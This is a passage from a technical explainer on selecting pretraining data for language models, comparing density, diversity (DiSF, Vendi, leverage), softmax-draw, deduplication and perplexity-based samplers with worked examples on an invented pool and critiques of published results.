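| Shop and boilerplate pages | 500 | 80 | 87.5 | 50% | 21.9% |
| Forum posts | 250 | 80 | 87.5 | 25% | 21.9% |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 100 | 80 | 87.5 | 10% | 21.9% |
| Code or technical pages | 100 | 80 | 87.5 | 10% | 21.9% |
| Garbled pages | 50 | 80 | 50 | 5% | 12.5% |

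These are targets. An actual draw would come out less even, because the small groups run low as it goes on.

The selection includes every kind of document, unlike either quality selection in the previous section. But garbled text, which is useless for training, has risen from 5% to 12.5% of the documents. Sachdeva and colleagues say that low-density regions hold "outliers, noise, and unique/rare inputs". A transcribed ship's log and a page of broken characters can have the same low density score, so the sampler will be more likely to select both.

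The coverage selection still raises average quality. With the language-model ratings from the previous section, it averages 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the whole pool and 0.65 for the rater's own selection. Removing four-fifths of the shop pages raises the average more than the extra garbled pages lower it. If the developer deleted the garbled pages first, the selection would have 100 documents of each remaining kind and an average rating of 0.575. C4's makers had already cleaned it with rules, so Density sampling had less rubbish to pick up there than it would in a raw crawl.

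The result also depends on the assumption that each kind of document fills an equal volume of the embedding space. Uniform sampling draws from each region in proportion to its volume, and some kinds may fill much less space than others, since near-copies lie very close together. If the shop pages filled only a tenth of the volume of each other kind, the selection would take every article, code page and garbled page, about 136 forum posts and only 14 shop pages. The volumes come from the embedding model, so a different model could produce a different balance from the same pool.

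### Even density and geometric spread

Even density is one way to define coverage. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* that documents can be evenly spread and still occupy only a few of the directions the embedding space allows. Points spaced evenly around a flat circle in a room, for example, have uniform density along the circle but extend in only two of the three dimensions. The theorem guarantees uniformity only where P is not zero, that is, where the pool already has text, and that region may also extend in only a few directions.

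A set made up mostly of duplicates can also score high on geometric spread. In a two-dimensional embedding space, 500 copies of one document and 500 copies of another whose embedding is at right angles to the first extend equally in both directions, exactly as much as 1,000 different documents evenly spaced around a circle. A measure of geometric spread gives both sets the same value, although the first has only two distinct documents, so the measure needs to be combined with deduplication.

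### Measures of a whole set

**Average pairwise distance**, the simplest measure, is 1 minus the average pairwise similarity introduced earlier. If embeddings are scaled to length 1 and compared by dot product, the sum of the similarities over all pairs equals the squared length of the sum of the embeddings, apart from a fixed term, so the measure depends only on the size of the set and the average embedding. Four documents pointing north, east, south and west therefore get the same score, 4/3, as two copies of a document pointing east and two copies of one pointing west.

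**Facility location**, the standard form of coverage, has this formula:

coverage(U) = (1/N) × Σ max K(x, y)

Here y runs over the N documents in the pool and x over the selected ones. In the invented pool, suppose any two shop pages have a similarity of 0.98, any two forum posts 0.5, and a garbled page has no similarity to any other document. Ignoring the factor 1/N, the first shop page adds about 490 to the sum because it represents all the other shop pages well. The first forum post adds about 125 and the first garbled page only 1, so facility location puts noise far down the list. It doesn't exclude noise, though, because a second shop page adds only 0.02 and so comes after the garbled pages.

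**The DiSF measure** (diversified file selection), from Fan, Du and colleagues' *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-training Data via Diversified File Selection* (2025), measures how a set's embeddings spread across different directions. The method standardises each of the d numbers in the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the set, then computes their covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. The eigenvalues of C give the amount of spread along d perpendicular directions. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the set varies mostly along a few directions, which is called dimensional collapse.

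The researchers took the 500 documents that each of several methods ranked highest and checked for collapse by dividing the sum of the largest eigenvalues by the total. Selecting for similarity to Wikipedia and books, or for writing style, concentrated the variance in a few directions much more than DiSF did. INGENIOUS, an earlier method based on facility location, spread the variance more evenly than these quality filters but less evenly than DiSF.

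Calculating eigenvalues for every possible set would be slow, but there is a shortcut:

Σ (λ_i − average λ)² = ‖C‖² − d

Here ‖C‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in C. The identity holds because every standardised number has variance 1, so the eigenvalues add up to d and average 1. For example, if two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The left side is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and the right side is 1 + 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 − 2, also 1.62. DiSF therefore selects documents that keep ‖C‖ as small as possible, adding them one at a time within batches. Fan and colleagues used this method to choose 1.5% of the files in SlimPajama, a large public text collection. They report that, with a training budget of 50 billion tokens, models trained on these files were better than models trained on the full collection.

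**The Vendi score** gives an effective number of different documents. Take the matrix of similarities between all selected documents, scale its eigenvalues so that they add up to 1, and call them s_i. Then

Vendi = exp(−Σ s_i × ln s_i)

The Vendi score is 1 for a set of identical documents and n for n documents whose embeddings are at right angles to one another. If nine embeddings point east and one points north, the nonzero eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. Adding a document whose embedding points north raises the score to 1.61, while adding one whose embedding points east lowers it to 1.36. Lee and colleagues' method, Spokes, selects documents by following the gradient of a Vendi-based measure.

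### Leverage scores

A leverage score measures how much a candidate document would extend the set that a developer has already selected. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n selected embeddings, each of length 1, and let z be the candidate's embedding. Ma and colleagues define

G = (1/n) XᵀX + λI
leverage(z) = zᵀ G⁻¹ z

Here λ is a small constant that keeps G invertible, and has nothing to do with the eigenvalues above. The determinant of G measures the squared volume that the selected embeddings span, and the leverage score is the proportional increase in the determinant when z joins:

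leverage(z) = det(G + zzᵀ) / det(G) − 1

This follows from the matrix determinant lemma, det(G + zzᵀ) = det(G) × (1 + zᵀG⁻¹z). Strictly, a new document would enter G with a weight of about 1/n rather than 1, but that hardly changes the candidates' ranking.

Of the ten documents in the Vendi example, nine point east, (1, 0), and one points north, (0, 1). If we ignore λ, G has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 0.09.

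- Another document pointing east has leverage 1/0.9, or 1.1.
- Another pointing north has leverage 1/0.1 = 10. The determinant identity gives the same answer, since adding it turns the diagonal into 0.9 and 1.1, and 0.99/0.09 − 1 = 10.
- A document at (0.6, 0.8), between the two, has leverage 0.36/0.9 + 0.64/0.1 = 6.8.

In general, leverage is the sum of the squared components of z along the set's principal directions, each divided by that direction's share of the spread. Leverage therefore gives the most weight to directions that are rare in the selected set. DiSF and the Vendi score also favor rare directions, but less strongly. The table compares the weight that each of the three gives to a small addition along directions that account for 75%, 24% and 1% of the spread.

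| Measure | Weight at share s | 75% | 24% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiSF | −s | −0.75 | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| Vendi score | −ln s | 0.29 | 1.43 | 4.61 |
| Leverage | 1/s | 1.33 | 4.17 | 100 |

Ma and colleagues give an example in which this changes the choice. One candidate has half of its squared length in the 24% direction and half in the 1% direction. The other has one-sixth in the 75% direction and five-sixths in the 1% direction. DiSF scores the first slightly higher (−0.125 against −0.133) because it penalises the second for overlapping with the most common direction. Leverage scores the second higher (84 against 52), as does the Vendi score (3.9 against 3.0). The comparison leaves out DiSF's standardisation step, so it may not hold exactly in practice.

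The sensitivity of leverage scores to unusual documents is a weakness when the pool contains garbled text. A garbled page that lies along a direction few other documents use gets a very high score, and the formula doesn't distinguish it from a rare but useful document.

The selection algorithm divides the pool into batches of about 1,000 documents and starts each batch with a few random picks. It then computes G, scores the remaining candidates, adds those with the highest leverage, updates G and repeats until it has filled the batch's quota. It needs only one factorisation of G to score every candidate in a round, whereas DiSF recomputes the covariance matrix for each candidate. On one Common Crawl snapshot, leverage sampling took 3 hours and DiSF took 217 hours.

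### How the coverage methods compare

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on about 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, which they had cleaned and deduplicated but not filtered for quality. They selected 40% or 50% of the documents and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, so they did not need to repeat any text. The accuracy figures are averages over seven multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The Vendi scores are for the 40% selections.

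| Method | Vendi score | Accuracy, 50% selected | Accuracy, 40% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 203.8 | 48.17% | 48.91% |
| DiSF | 186.6 | 47.83% | 48.35% |
| Density | 177.8 | 47.51% | 47.98% |
| Random | 168.1 | 47.66% | 47.66% |

Leverage sampling also came first on the other six diversity measures, though this is partly to be expected, because the algorithm directly maximises something close to several of them. Two of the seven are also the same measure, since the reported "entropy" is the logarithm of the Vendi score. The quality filter DCLM-fastText had a Vendi score of 178.9, slightly above Density's and well above random selection's. So a quality filter that keeps 40% of a pool need not produce the collapse that Fan and colleagues saw in the top 500 documents.

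The accuracy gaps are small. Leverage sampling beat random selection by 0.51 points at the 50% ratio and 1.25 at 40%, and beat DiSF by 0.34 and 0.56 at the same ratios. The larger gain in the paper's abstract, 1.31 points, is over DSIR, which selects text that resembles Wikipedia and books. Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. The random baseline has the same score at both ratios on every test, so it seems to be a single model.

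Some of the gaps could easily be due to chance. Scores on four of the tests are all whole tenths of a percentage point, which suggests 1,000 questions each. With about that many questions per test, one model's seven-test average has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, before counting variation between training runs. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models answer the same questions. Still, on the harder of the two science tests, leverage sampling came first at 50% and last at 40%.

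The Density sampler in this comparison also differs from the original. Ma and colleagues used a different embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, on the first 512 tokens of each web page. Their hash functions divide the space with 18 random planes and put two documents in the same bucket only if they fall on the same side of every plane. Two documents with a cosine similarity of 0.95 share a bucket about 15% of the time. At a similarity of 0.18, about the average in a random sample of this pool, they share one about once in 37,000 tries. This definition of a neighbour appears to be much stricter than the one in the original experiments, and Density still finished slightly below random selection at one ratio and slightly above it at the other.

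The methods were also tested on computer code, using models trained on 70% web text and 30% code. Each method selected 40% or 50% of the code, which was then combined with two different selections of web text. Results were measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the test programs, so lower is better. Leverage sampling had the lowest figure in all four comparisons. Its lead over DiSF was largest, at 0.627 against 0.652, when it selected 50% of the code and had also selected the web text. Its smallest lead over the runner-up was 0.650 against 0.652.

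Leverage sampling came first in all six comparisons, two on web text and four on code. That consistency is better evidence for the method than its lead in any one comparison. The evidence for ranking the other methods is much weaker. On code, Density ranked anywhere from second place to last, and random selection beat both Density and DiSF in one of the four comparisons.

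## From scores to a sample: cut-offs, weighted draws and clusters

The developer needs a drawing rule to turn scores into a training set, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of score. Density sampling, for example, lost coverage when Sachdeva and colleagues replaced its weighted draw with a cut-off.

### Five drawing rules

The simplest rules are cut-offs. Top-k selection keeps the k documents with the highest scores, bottom-k keeps the k lowest, and a middle band keeps those around the median. The other two rules leave something to chance. Inverse propensity sampling, as in Density sampling, draws by 1/score. A softmax draw uses

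p(document) ∝ exp(s/τ)

where s is the document's score and τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is close to 0, a small difference in score makes a huge difference in probability, so the draw turns into top-k selection. When τ is very large, every document has almost the same chance, as in random selection.

The same rule can pick out very different text when the score changes.

| Rule | Score is density | Score is perplexity | Score is a rater's mark |
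|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest | Near-copies | Noise, jargon and rare subjects | The rater's favourites |
| Keep the lowest | Rare text and garbled text | Text like the scoring model's training data, and repetition | The worst text |
| Keep the middle | Neither near-copies nor oddities | Ordinary web text | Mediocre text |
| Draw by 1/score | An even spread | Mostly easy text | Mostly bad text |
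| Softmax draw | Mostly near-copies | Mostly hard text and noise | Mostly good text, with some of the rest |

Keeping only the middle band of scores makes sense for density and perplexity because text at both extremes is undesirable. With a rater's score, only the text at one end is bad, so keeping the middle band would needlessly discard the best documents.

Sachdeva and colleagues write that inverse propensity sampling evens out the selection when the score is density or perplexity. For perplexity, this is true only if the score is the probability that the scoring model gives the text, which falls as perplexity rises. Drawing 400 documents from the invented pool with probability proportional to 1/perplexity would give, on average, about 243 shop pages, 63 of the 100 encyclopaedia articles and only 20 code pages, a less even spread than the pool itself. Drawing in proportion to perplexity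 would give about 144 shop pages, 123 forum posts, 64 code pages and 20 articles, but also 49 of the 50 garbled pages.

Even that second draw is not true inverse propensity sampling, which would weight each document by the inverse of its probability. A document of n tokens has probability perplexity^(−n), so two 500-token documents with perplexities of 20 and 40 differ in probability by a factor of 2^500. With weights that unequal, the draw would amount to a cut-off that keeps the longest and strangest pages.

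Inverse propensity sampling is also a special case of the softmax draw. If s is minus the logarithm of the density S, then exp(s/τ) equals S^(−1/τ), which is 1/S when τ is 1. Lowering τ therefore makes Density sampling favor low-density documents more strongly. Even with the nearly constant density scores that Sachdeva and colleagues charted, a τ of 0.1 would give the least dense documents nearly five times the weight of the densest.

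### Trading quality for diversity with a temperature

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used the softmax draw to balance a rater's scores against diversity. Drawing documents one at a time from a pool of millions would be slow, so the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 for each document, adds −ln(−ln u) to the document's s/τ, and keeps the k documents with the highest totals. A softmax draw is therefore top-k selection on scores with random noise added, and a higher temperature gives the noise more influence.

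The draw is also the best possible one in a specific sense. Let p(x) be the share of the pool made up of text x, and q(x) its share of the selection. For a small sample from a large pool, the softmax draw maximises

average rating − τ × Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selection's mixture is from the pool's. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/τ), which is the softmax draw. No other selection that shifts the mixture by the same amount has a higher average rating. Wettig and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to adjust a finished model to people's preferences, has the same objective.

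The table shows the effect in the invented pool, giving the expected results of drawing 400 documents. It uses the same language-model ratings as before, rescaled to have a variance of 1, as Wettig and colleagues did.

| Kind of document | Random | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop and boilerplate pages | 200 | 143 | 95 | 0 |
| Forum posts | 100 | 114 | 125 | 200 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 40 | 74 | 97 | 100 |
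| Code or technical pages | 40 | 59 | 78 | 100 |
| Garbled pages | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Average rating | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

At a temperature of 1, the draw raises the average rating about two-thirds as much as top-k selection does, and it still includes 95 shop pages.

To test the rule on real text, Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They turned the comparisons into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the judge prefers text B to text A depends only on the difference between their ratings:

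P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

They trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to rate 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama. For each quality, they selected 30 billion tokens, about 12% of the pool, by top-k selection and softmax draws at temperatures of 1 and 2. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for a single pass over the selected tokens. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests and perplexity (lower is better) on held-out SlimPajama text.

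| Quality rated | Accuracy, top-k | Accuracy, τ = 2 | Perplexity, top-k | Perplexity, τ = 1 | Perplexity, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 42.6% | 45.0% | 11.09 | 9.04 | 8.90 |
| Facts and trivia | 41.3% | 46.2% | 10.91 | 9.08 | 8.91 |
| Educational value | 40.2% | 46.7% | 11.22 | 9.08 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 42.6% | 46.0% | 11.28 | 9.11 | 8.93 |

Top-k selection did worse than random selection, which gave an accuracy of 45.0% and a perplexity of 8.96. Switching from top-k to a softmax draw at a temperature of 2 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.5 points, while the gap between the best and worst of the four qualities was 2.4 points under top-k and 1.7 under the softmax draw. Educational value was the worst quality to select for with top-k and the best with the softmax draw, so a developer who had tried only top-k would have rejected the most useful score.

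Top-k caused this damage even though Wettig and colleagues took the same proportion of text from each source in SlimPajama, such as Wikipedia, books and code. The cut-off could therefore narrow the selection only within each source.

They also ran a control that selected the documents with the lowest ratings. With a strict cut-off, perplexities were between 10.90 and 11.28, within 0.01 of the results for the highest-rated documents on all four qualities. The match is so close that the published table may contain a mistake. If the figures are right, selecting so narrowly raised perplexity, whether the documents were rated high or low. But the held-out text is a random sample of the same collection, so the perplexity test penalises any change in the mixture.

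The gains over random selection are much less certain than the losses from top-k. At a temperature of 2, selecting for educational value beat random selection on all ten tests, by 1.8 points on average. In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues trained on the same random set in two orders, from low to high required expertise and from high to low. Although the orders are opposites, both improved average accuracy by about half a point over a shuffled order, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The researchers didn't try any temperature between 2 and random selection, so the best value could be higher than 2.

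Sampling at a temperature of 2 still changes the mixture. When Wettig and colleagues drew 10% of a set of personal and company web pages by educational value, they kept 16% of the pages about research and universities but only 6% of those about women's fashion. Top-k selection made such differences much larger.

### The top 100 billion tokens against a sample of the top 700 billion

A simpler way to loosen a cut-off is to draw at random from a wider band, as He and colleagues did. They compared this method with a strict cut-off using each of two scores, perplexity and an average of several quality scores. For each score, they trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the top 100 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC and another on 100 billion tokens drawn at random from the top 700 billion. Average accuracy on five tests was as follows.

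| Score | Top 100 billion | Sample from the top 700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Averaged quality scores | 58.6% | 63.7% |

With a strict cut-off, perplexity beat the quality scores by four points. With the looser rule, the two were almost level, and both beat a random draw from the whole dataset, which gave 63.2%, by only about half a point.

The strict cut-off did the most harm on tests of common sense. With selection by perplexity, accuracy on HellaSwag was 54.7% with the top 100 billion and 58.4% with the sample. The top 100 billion did better on the harder set of school science questions, at 37.9% against 36.1%. A narrow selection of easy-to-predict text may lack the descriptions of everyday life that help with common sense.

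There are two reasons for caution about the averaged scores. First, the published table appears to list their results on the easier science questions in the wrong rows, since the overall averages are correct only if the two figures are swapped. Second, He and colleagues had a language model rate text on 11 criteria, recombined the ratings into uncorrelated components (the basis of their ODiS method), and averaged the first four. The sign of such a component is arbitrary, so a high value does not necessarily mean better text, and part of the five-point gap may arise because the score measures quality poorly at the top of its range.

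Scoring errors are a general problem for strict cut-offs, because the very top of a ranking contains the documents that the scorer overrates most as well as the best ones. Among the texts with high educational ratings, Wettig and colleagues found some that were about schools and universities but taught the reader nothing. Sorscher and colleagues calculated how much an imperfect score matters in their perceptron theory, in which the student that scores the examples has a boundary at some angle to the teacher's. With plentiful data and an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit rises to 46%. Perceptrons are very different from language models, but the selections by Wettig and colleagues and by He and colleagues kept a much smaller share of the data than either limit.

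Sachdeva and colleagues nevertheless chose top-k selection for Ask-LLM because they expected the probability of "yes" to measure quality reliably. That is reasonable if the scorer is good enough, but they did not compare top-k selection with a softmax draw on the same scores.

### SemDeDup: removing near neighbours

Clustering samplers divide the pool into groups of similar documents instead of ranking it as a whole. Most use k-means, which places k points, called centroids, in embedding space and assigns each document to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average position of its documents, and repeats the assignment and the move until the groups barely change.

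Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, used k-means to find semantic duplicates, documents with nearly the same content but not the same words. For C4, they embedded each document with a language model of 125 million parameters and formed 11,000 clusters. Within each cluster, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of documents and treated a pair as duplicates if their similarity was at least 1 − ε, for a small threshold ε. They kept only one document from each group of duplicates.

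Comparing documents only within clusters reduces the number of comparisons, by a factor of about 40,000 for one set of 440 million images. The method misses duplicates that fall in different clusters, but Abbas and colleagues estimated that it found 89–95% of all duplicates.

SemDeDup keeps the duplicate farthest from the cluster centroid, although Sachdeva and colleagues describe it as preferring documents close to the centroid. The choice made little difference when Abbas and colleagues trained image models on 40% of their images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was 66.90% when they kept the farthest copy, 66.90% with a random copy and 66.73% with the nearest.

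A developer can use this step to select explicitly for quality. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied the same approach to the training clips for a set of video models and kept the highest-resolution copy from each group, which removed about 30% of the data. The equivalent for text would be to keep the highest-rated copy. NVIDIA's data-curation software now includes SemDeDup and keeps one representative of each group.

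The threshold, ε, affects the result more. Abbas and colleagues chose it by trying values on 10% of the clusters and picking the one that gave the dataset size they wanted, not by deciding what a duplicate is. For the images, an ε of 0.00095 removed 20% of the data and 0.26 removed 80%. On C4, a low threshold removed pages from one template in which only a name or a place had changed. A higher one also removed advertisements for Nike shoes that shared no template. With a small enough data budget, deduplication becomes a judgement about how many texts on one subject a model needs.

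*CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, criticises fixed similarity thresholds such as 0.95 for deleting too much near the boundary. It instead applies a weighted vote to documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, which preserves more technical documents. Manuals and reference pages often share a layout and much of their vocabulary, so a fixed threshold may treat different ones as copies.

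Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that SemDeDup does not remove bad or misleading data. In the invented pool, a threshold of 0.95 would reduce the 500 shop pages to one but keep all 50 garbled pages, because they resemble nothing else. This would leave 501 documents, and the budget is 400. Suppose any two forum posts have a similarity of 0.5, as before, and other pairs are less alike. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would then reduce the forum posts to one as well, leaving 252 documents, so no threshold gives 400. In real pools the count would fall more gradually as the threshold drops, but Wettig and colleagues also treat the two steps separately, recommending deduplicating first and then selecting a set of a given size.

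### SSL prototypes: removing typical examples

Sorscher and colleagues clustered the images in ImageNet using embeddings from a self-supervised learning (SSL) model, which is trained without human labels. They defined the difficulty of an image as its distance to the nearest centroid. They regarded the images closest to the centroids as prototypes and removed them. Removing 20% of the images this way did not reduce accuracy.

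Sachdeva and colleagues group the method with coverage samplers, but it began as a difficulty score that used an example's distance from a centroid to estimate how hard it was. It is based on the judgement that typical examples are redundant and unusual ones are worth keeping. The easiest images in a cluster were nearly alike, and the hardest looked like outliers. Outliers in a curated set of photographs are still photographs of something, but on the web they may be pages of broken characters.

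Sachdeva and colleagues are inconsistent about which points the method keeps. In one passage they compare it to keeping the most common text, but they describe their own version as removing the points closest to the centroids, as the original does.

The method can also reduce coverage. Sorscher and colleagues found that every pruning score they tested on ImageNet made the classes more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy, so they had to rebalance the classes afterwards. Web text has no class labels to rebalance with. In the invented pool, the method has to remove 600 documents. The near-identical shop pages lie closest to their centroid, so it removes all 500 of them first. The next 100 come from whichever remaining kind is most uniform. If that is the encyclopaedia articles, the method deletes all of them and keeps all the garbled pages.

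### D4: deduplicating, then removing typical text

Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, combined the two methods after looking at clusters of web text by hand. Some clusters held almost nothing but pages from one template, including advertisements for Nike shoes. Such clusters use up centroids that could otherwise mark real subjects, and then distance from a centroid says little about how typical a document is of its subject. D4 therefore has three steps:

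1. Run SemDeDup and keep 75% of the documents.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again from scratch.
3. Remove the documents closest to the new centroids until the set has the required size.

To keep 25% of the pool overall, the last step has to keep a third of what SemDeDup leaves. The second step matters because reusing the old clusters made the trained models clearly worse.

Tirumala and colleagues compared D4 with random selection by training models with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The D4 model matched the perplexity of the random-selection model with about 20% fewer training steps, and its accuracy on 16 language tasks was about 2 points higher. The shorter training saved about 4,300 GPU-hours, but embedding the pool used 888 of them. In a separate test with smaller models, two passes over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 worked better than one pass over 40 billion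 random tokens.

Models trained on D4's selections were worse than the baseline at predicting held-out pages from C4 and Common Crawl. They did worst on easy pages close to the centroids, where D4 had thinned out the training data. Tirumala and colleagues argue that these pages are a poor test because they closely resemble the training data and because, across their models, better results on them went with slightly lower accuracy on tasks. That is a reasonable argument for a developer who cares about tasks, but the thinning still reduces coverage. Density sampling preserved performance on held-out C4 text better than any other method that Sachdeva and colleagues tried, as expected given that its draw was close to random.

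D4 also relied on earlier quality filtering. Tirumala and colleagues started from Common Crawl text that had already been through the CCNet pipeline and a separate step that removed near-identical pages. A sampler that favours outliers is much safer on such text than on a raw crawl.

### What each sampler favours and loses

| Sampler | What it scores | How it draws | What it favours | What it loses |
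|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Perplexity | Keeps the lowest | Text like the scoring model's training data, and repetition | Niche subjects, code, informal writing |
| Middle-band perplexity | Perplexity | Keeps those around the median | Ordinary web text | The hardest text and the easiest, including some edited prose |
| Reference-set classifier | Resemblance to the reference set | Keeps the highest | Text in the style of the reference set | Good text in other styles |
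| Ask-LLM | Probability of "yes" | Keeps the highest | Text that looks informative | Kinds of text that the rater marks down as a group |
| QuRating | Ratings from paired comparisons | Softmax draw | Highly rated text, with some of the rest | Some average quality |
| Wide-band sample | Perplexity or quality scores | Random draw from a wide top band | Text with fairly good scores | Everything below the band |
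| Density sampling | Number of neighbours | Inverse propensity sampling | Rare text, including garbled pages | Part of the most common text |
| SemDeDup | Similarity within a cluster | Keeps one of each group | Documents unlike any other | Near-copies, and different documents that look alike |
| SSL prototypes | Distance to the nearest centroid | Keeps the farthest | Unusual text, including noise | The most typical text on each subject |
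| D4 | Similarity, then distance to a new centroid | Keeps one of each group, then the farthest | Unusual text without near-copies | Ordinary web text |

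## How a scoring model's own training data changes what is covered

Sachdeva and colleagues describe a weakness of perplexity filters that they call in-distribution bias. They write that these filters end up "making decisions based on the data used to train the scoring model" rather than the dataset the developer wants to sample. A page gets a low perplexity if it resembles the scoring model's training text, whether or not it would be useful for training a new model.

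A scoring model's effect on coverage depends on whether its training text came from outside the pool, as Wikipedia did for CCNet, or from the pool itself.

### Outside scorers and pool scorers

A scoring model trained on text from outside the pool favours documents that resemble that text. CCNet's Wikipedia-trained models gave high perplexities to chatty blog comments, and would have done so even if the pool had contained nothing else, because the scores don't depend on the pool. The developer can at least predict which kind of text will be favoured, and may want this.

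When the scoring model is trained on the pool itself, a low perplexity means that the pool holds a lot of similar text. Perplexity then works much like a density score, and keeping the text with the lowest values favors dense regions of the pool, which is the opposite of what Density sampling does.

A kind of text doesn't score well just because there is a lot of it, though. Suppose a model has learned the pool perfectly. Its loss on a document x, which has n tokens and belongs to kind g, is

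L(x) = −(1/n) × ln p(x | g) − (1/n) × ln p(g)

An ideal scorer's loss on a document depends on p(g), the share of the pool made up by documents of its kind, and p(x | g), the probability of the document among documents of that kind. For a 500-token page, the kind's share adds about 0.001 to the per-token loss if the kind makes up half the pool and 0.005 if it makes up a tenth. Typical losses are around 3 or 4, so the share hardly matters by itself. Similarity within the kind matters far more, because a model trained on many copies of a template can predict the next copy almost word for word. Real, imperfect scorers also tend to predict a common kind better because more of their training text was of that kind.

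Sachdeva and colleagues appear to have used pool scorers for perplexity filtering. Their scorers were T5 models of five sizes and five checkpoints saved during the training of T5-Large. The original T5 was trained on C4, the dataset that the filter had to sample. So these experiments probably didn't have the mismatch between the scorer's training data and the data to sample that the definition of in-distribution bias refers to.

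The perplexity filter ranked the Amiga page near the bottom of C4 and the repetitive plumber's advertisement near the top, mistakes one would expect from a pool scorer. Consistent with this, a T5-Large model trained on the 20% of C4 that the filter chose did worse than one trained on a random 20% in seven of eight groups of tests. These results are evidence against keeping the text with the lowest perplexity under a pool scorer, but we can conclude little from them about outside scorers, which did better in the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Marion and colleagues.

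A pool scorer has also trained on the documents it scores, possibly more than once. If the T5-Large checkpoints used the same batch size as the paper's other models, the one at 20,000 steps had seen about 6% of C4 and the one at 700,000 steps had made two passes over it. Sachdeva and colleagues found that T5-Large, early in its training, produced rankings similar to those from the much smaller T5-Small, but its rankings became more distinctive as training went on. So a document's perplexity rank depends on both what the scorer trained on and how long it trained.

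### A second perplexity selection from the invented corpus

The earlier perplexity selection from the invented pool used a scorer trained on encyclopaedia text. The table adds perplexities from a scorer trained on the pool itself. The developer again keeps the 400 documents with the lowest perplexity.

| Kind of document | In the pool | Perplexity, encyclopaedia scorer | Kept | Perplexity, pool scorer | Kept |
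|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop and boilerplate pages | 500 | 30 | 300 | 15 | 400 |
| Forum posts | 250 | 60 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 100 | 20 | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Code or technical pages | 100 | 90 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Garbled pages | 50 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

All 400 selected pages are shop pages, whereas the encyclopaedia scorer kept the articles. These shop pages have an average rating of 0.2, compared with 0.39 for the whole pool, and are in effect one page repeated 400 times.

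Keeping the middle of the ranking partly solves the problem. Documents 301 to 700 are now 200 shop pages and 200 forum posts, and their average rating of 0.35 is still below that of a random draw.

Deduplication helps much more. If the developer first reduces the 500 shop pages to one, the 400 documents with the lowest perplexity are that page, all 250 forum posts, all 100 articles and 49 of the 100 code pages, and the average rating rises to 0.62. Most of the damage in this example came from the near-copies. A milder bias remains against code, which is unlike everything else in the pool except the garbled pages.

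### The ratio behind a classifier's score

A quality classifier trains on two collections, a reference set and a sample of the pool, and both affect its scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out how. Suppose that the classifier sees equal numbers of documents from each collection and tells them apart as well as anything could. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of a document x in the reference set and p_pool(x) its probability in the pool. By Bayes' rule, the score is

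s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_pool(x)

The classifier score s always rises with the ratio r, so ranking documents by s is the same as ranking them by r. A document ranks high if it is common in the reference set, rare in the pool, or both.

For the invented pool, suppose the reference set is 60% encyclopaedia articles, 20% forum posts, 10% code and 10% shop pages. The last two columns of the table compare the cut-off that classifier filters use with a draw of 400 documents in which each document's chance of selection is proportional to r.

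| Kind of document | Share of the pool | Share of the reference set | Ratio r | Classifier score | Kept by cut-off | Kept by weighted draw, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 10% | 60% | 6 | 0.86 | 100 | 100 |
| Code or technical pages | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 65 |
| Forum posts | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.44 | 200 | 141 |
| Shop and boilerplate pages | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0 | 94 |
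| Garbled pages | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Code and shop pages are equally common in the reference set, but code scores 0.50 and shop pages score 0.17 because the pool has five times as many shop pages as code pages. An outside perplexity scorer does not adjust for how common each type of page is in the pool.

Density sampling draws text in proportion to 1/density, which amounts to dividing by p_pool. If the reference set were spread evenly over all kinds of text, drawing in proportion to r would be the same as Density sampling. Classifier filters therefore promote coverage to some extent, but a cut-off removes much of this effect, and real reference sets are far from even.

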